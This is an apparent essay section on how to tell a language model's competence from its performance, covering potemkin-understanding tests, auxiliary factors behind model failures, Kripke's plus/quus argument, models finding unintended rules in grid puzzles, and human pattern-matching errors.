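Two further tests relied on models to check themselves. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. In the other, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five more questions on the same concept, answered them and graded its answers. The researchers doubled some of the error rates so that guessing would score 1, which makes them look higher than the share of wrong answers:

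| Task | Published rate | Share wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judge its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

These errors are too common to be occasional slips, and they are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. It is less clear whether the models lacked the concepts, because the definition of potemkin understanding makes no allowance for occasional errors. A single wrong label makes *f* different from *f*\*, so a model that slipped once in a million answers would meet the definition, as would a poet who defined a haiku correctly and once miscounted a line. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They relied on examples of failures that they thought a person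 who understood the concept would not make.

They call the last figure in the table a lower bound because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But it is a lower bound only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding. The test also asked models to write slightly wrong answers on purpose and then grade them. If a model accidentally wrote a right answer and correctly graded it as right, the test would count a misunderstanding. This may help explain why OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, almost perfect, when judging its own examples but 0.66 when grading its own answers.

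### Failing with the rule intact

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes in their own language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". Such speakers also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their working memory is limited. By contrast, an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin can't understand a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language.

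Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for the limits each faces, as psychologists do with infants. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys, but perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands.

Some strange machine errors have similar explanations. Image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which no person would say unprompted, but the classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, participants picked the machine's label more often than chance, so the answer format accounted for part of the difference between people and machines.

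Critics can also overestimate people. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated picture of human competence. Comparing a chess model with a human player who never makes an illegal move risks this mistake.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. Researchers often warn that a model's success may not reflect competence, they point out, but rarely that its failure may not reflect incompetence. They describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can make a competent model fail:

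- The task may demand an unrelated skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because it did not require the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit, it first preferred "jars" for that something. With more repetitions, it preferred the right answer, "glow sticks".
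- Another mechanism may interfere. In a 2022 study, Neel Nanda and others found that a small network had formed a general circuit for modular addition, but memorised answers kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed them. Leela's forgotten chess puzzles are probably another case.

### How the defence could fail

Without restrictions, this defence could be used to excuse any failure, just as an unrestricted noise term could. It is informative only if it could turn out to be wrong, which suggests three requirements.

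The evidence for an interfering cause should not come only from the errors it is supposed to explain. Babies' clumsiness meets this requirement because it shows in everything they do with their hands.

Second, removing the cause should make the errors disappear without supplying what the system may have lacked. Giving a chess model a list of legal moves fails this requirement, because the model no longer needs to know the rules.

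Third, when a system fails partway through a procedure, its wrong answers should usually still show signs of the rule. "Swimmed" has the regular ending on the right stem, and "an arrent curgument" has the correct article for the wrong word. A queen's jump over a knight would show such signs if the move were legal on the board the model had recorded. "Membled", as the past tense of "mail", shows no sign of a rule that adds *-ed* to the stem.

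The defence sometimes fails. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never learn to talk, but their vocal tracts might be to blame. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Signing doesn't require a vocal tract, so his failure made the vocal tract a much less plausible explanation for why chimpanzees don't learn language.

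Firestone describes a similar result for the image networks of the time. Nine of them performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone looked for an unfair feature of the test, such as restricted labels or images that favoured human eyesight, and found none, so he concluded that the difference was probably real.

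In other cases, the dispute is over what counts as part of the competence. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. This can be tested, since a model with such a tool should recover. But a critic could answer that finding a letter's place in a new order is part of seeing the analogy. Millière and Rathkopf accept that people have to keep track of positions too, though people can look back at the scrambled alphabet. They count a factor as auxiliary if it is outside the concept under test and is caused by parts of the system that don't normally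 contribute to success. Experiments can settle the second condition more easily than the first.

Marcus's evidence about ChatGPT's queen meets none of these requirements, but it doesn't refute the defence either. It doesn't show which position the model had recorded, or whether the model would still have made the error if given a clear description of the board. The practical tests for slips could have helped answer these questions.

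### Plus and quus

To say that a wrong answer shows signs of a rule, one has to know which rule the system was following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument that nothing about a person settles this, even for addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his example. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

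- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and quus. The two functions differ on 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion wild, but asked what fact about the person shows it to be false.

The answer that the person was disposed to say 125 all along runs into two problems: people have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and they are disposed to make mistakes. If a clerk reliably forgets one carry in long sums, the clerk's dispositions match a function that equals the sum for short numbers and falls below it for some long ones. We can call the low answers mistakes only if we already know that the clerk means addition.

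Adder B presents the same problem when it loses a carry and answers 73,002 instead of 74,002. One could say that it adds with a bug, or that it flawlessly computes a function that isn't quite addition. Both descriptions predict the same answers and the same internal steps, so no experiment on the machine can decide between them. Kripke also argued that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. This helps less with a neural network, because nobody designed its steps. Its trainers wanted sums, so 73,002 is wrong for their purposes, but their intention doesn't show that the network had the rule for addition and failed to follow it.

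The most developed reply still explains meaning through dispositions, but only those a person has in normal conditions. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed that a person means addition by "plus" if, when sober, rested and undisturbed, they are stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that somebody who meant a quus-like function, and regularly got it wrong, could have the same disposition. Ruling this person out seems to require assuming that people in normal conditions mean addition by "plus", which the theory was supposed to explain.

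Båve argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions* that being disposed to give the sum of any two numbers is far too demanding a requirement, and that having a concept should require only steps so simple that people hardly ever get them wrong. He works this out for the concept "and". Someone who has it would immediately infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", and would just as readily infer the combined statement from its two parts, if they considered the inference and had no reason against it. On this approach, a person can get many long sums wrong without losing the concept of addition.

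Båve's proposal concerns people's concepts, but it suggests a sensible way to judge a machine by testing the small steps separately from the long tasks. If a system gets every column total and every carry right, but sometimes fails when it has to do twenty in a row, we have good reason to credit it with the procedure. The case for crediting the Qwen model that answered 42 to 1 × 21 with step-by-step multiplication is weak. Testing the steps limits the remaining alternatives to rules that differ from addition only in cases nobody has tried. It doesn't fully answer Kripke, because a quus-like rule could be one of them.

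### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 grid puzzles similar to but simpler than those LeGris and colleagues used. Each puzzle tests a basic concept, such as "above and below". The models received the grids as tables of numbers, each number standing for a colour, and had to give the answer and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

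In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent colour numbers and taking the second smallest. That rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

| Solver | Correct answers | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
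| People | 73% | about 7% |

The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks. About 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended, the figure for people would rise to about 26 per cent, almost the same as for o3. That assumption is extreme, and people's rules did mention objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers. But people also saw pictures instead of numbers, so colour codes could not mislead them.

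A stated rule may also differ from the one that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases they checked. A match is only limited evidence that the model used the rule, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 also matched its answer of 95. The researchers also ran 48 puzzles three times, and a model's rules fell into the same category every time in only about 55 per cent of the cases they could compare.

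When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models worked out the rule more often than their accuracy suggested. Gemini gave the right grid for 5.8 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. For o3 the figures were 29.2 and 40.0 per cent. This looks like a performance problem, caused partly by the models often misjudging the size of the grid. Letting o3 run code, which it could use to analyse the image, raised its accuracy from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent.

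An unintended rule can still be a good one. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks a competence because it works differently from people. A network that adds by a general method can still add, even if no person uses that method. In their view, a huge table of memorised sums isn't competence, because it can't handle a sum it doesn't contain. Competence depends on how far the method generalises. Claude's rule for the middle colour fails this standard, because renumbering the colours could change its answer without changing the puzzle. Beger and colleagues likewise don't call unintended rules incorrect, though they argue that models will need human abstractions to work well with people.

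### People who match patterns

The sceptic assumes that people reason by applying rules. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on short everyday stories with two possible endings. People chose the right ending only 71 per cent of the time. In one story, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder". When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent chose "colder", although about half would have done so by guessing.

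Such errors are hard to dismiss as lapses of attention, and they look more like bugs than slips, in the terms used for subtraction. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later in the session. The errors also depended on the content in ways that the models' errors predicted.

Studdiford and Lupyan also cite Lupyan's earlier finding that people who can state how to tell even numbers from odd ones often mistake 798 for odd. These people define the concept correctly but then misapply it, as Mancoridis and colleagues say models do. If people who understand even numbers make this error, a similar error by a model is weaker evidence that it lacks the concept.

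The stew question is less convincing. Readers usually assume that a story mentions a stove because it matters, and stew normally heats on a stove while coffee often doesn't. So the answer "warmer" may come from a sensible reading of an odd story. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions are somewhat ambiguous.

They then looked inside Google's gemma-4-12b, a model whose errors resembled people's. Some attention heads responded mainly to the things in a story, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to relations such as "north of". Switching off the first group made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second had less effect. This is direct evidence of how the model works, but only indirect evidence about people, since different mechanisms can produce similar errors. The strongest models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90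 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 per cent.

Studdiford and Lupyan don't claim that people lack abstract rules. People can recognize their mistakes when they reflect, and they use pen and paper when a task needs exact steps. A person can therefore have a rule and still answer from a familiar pattern, even repeatedly on the same question. If a model can do this too, a persistent error doesn't show that it lacks the rule. Pointing out that people make the same error doesn't help defend the model either, because both may have made it by matching patterns.
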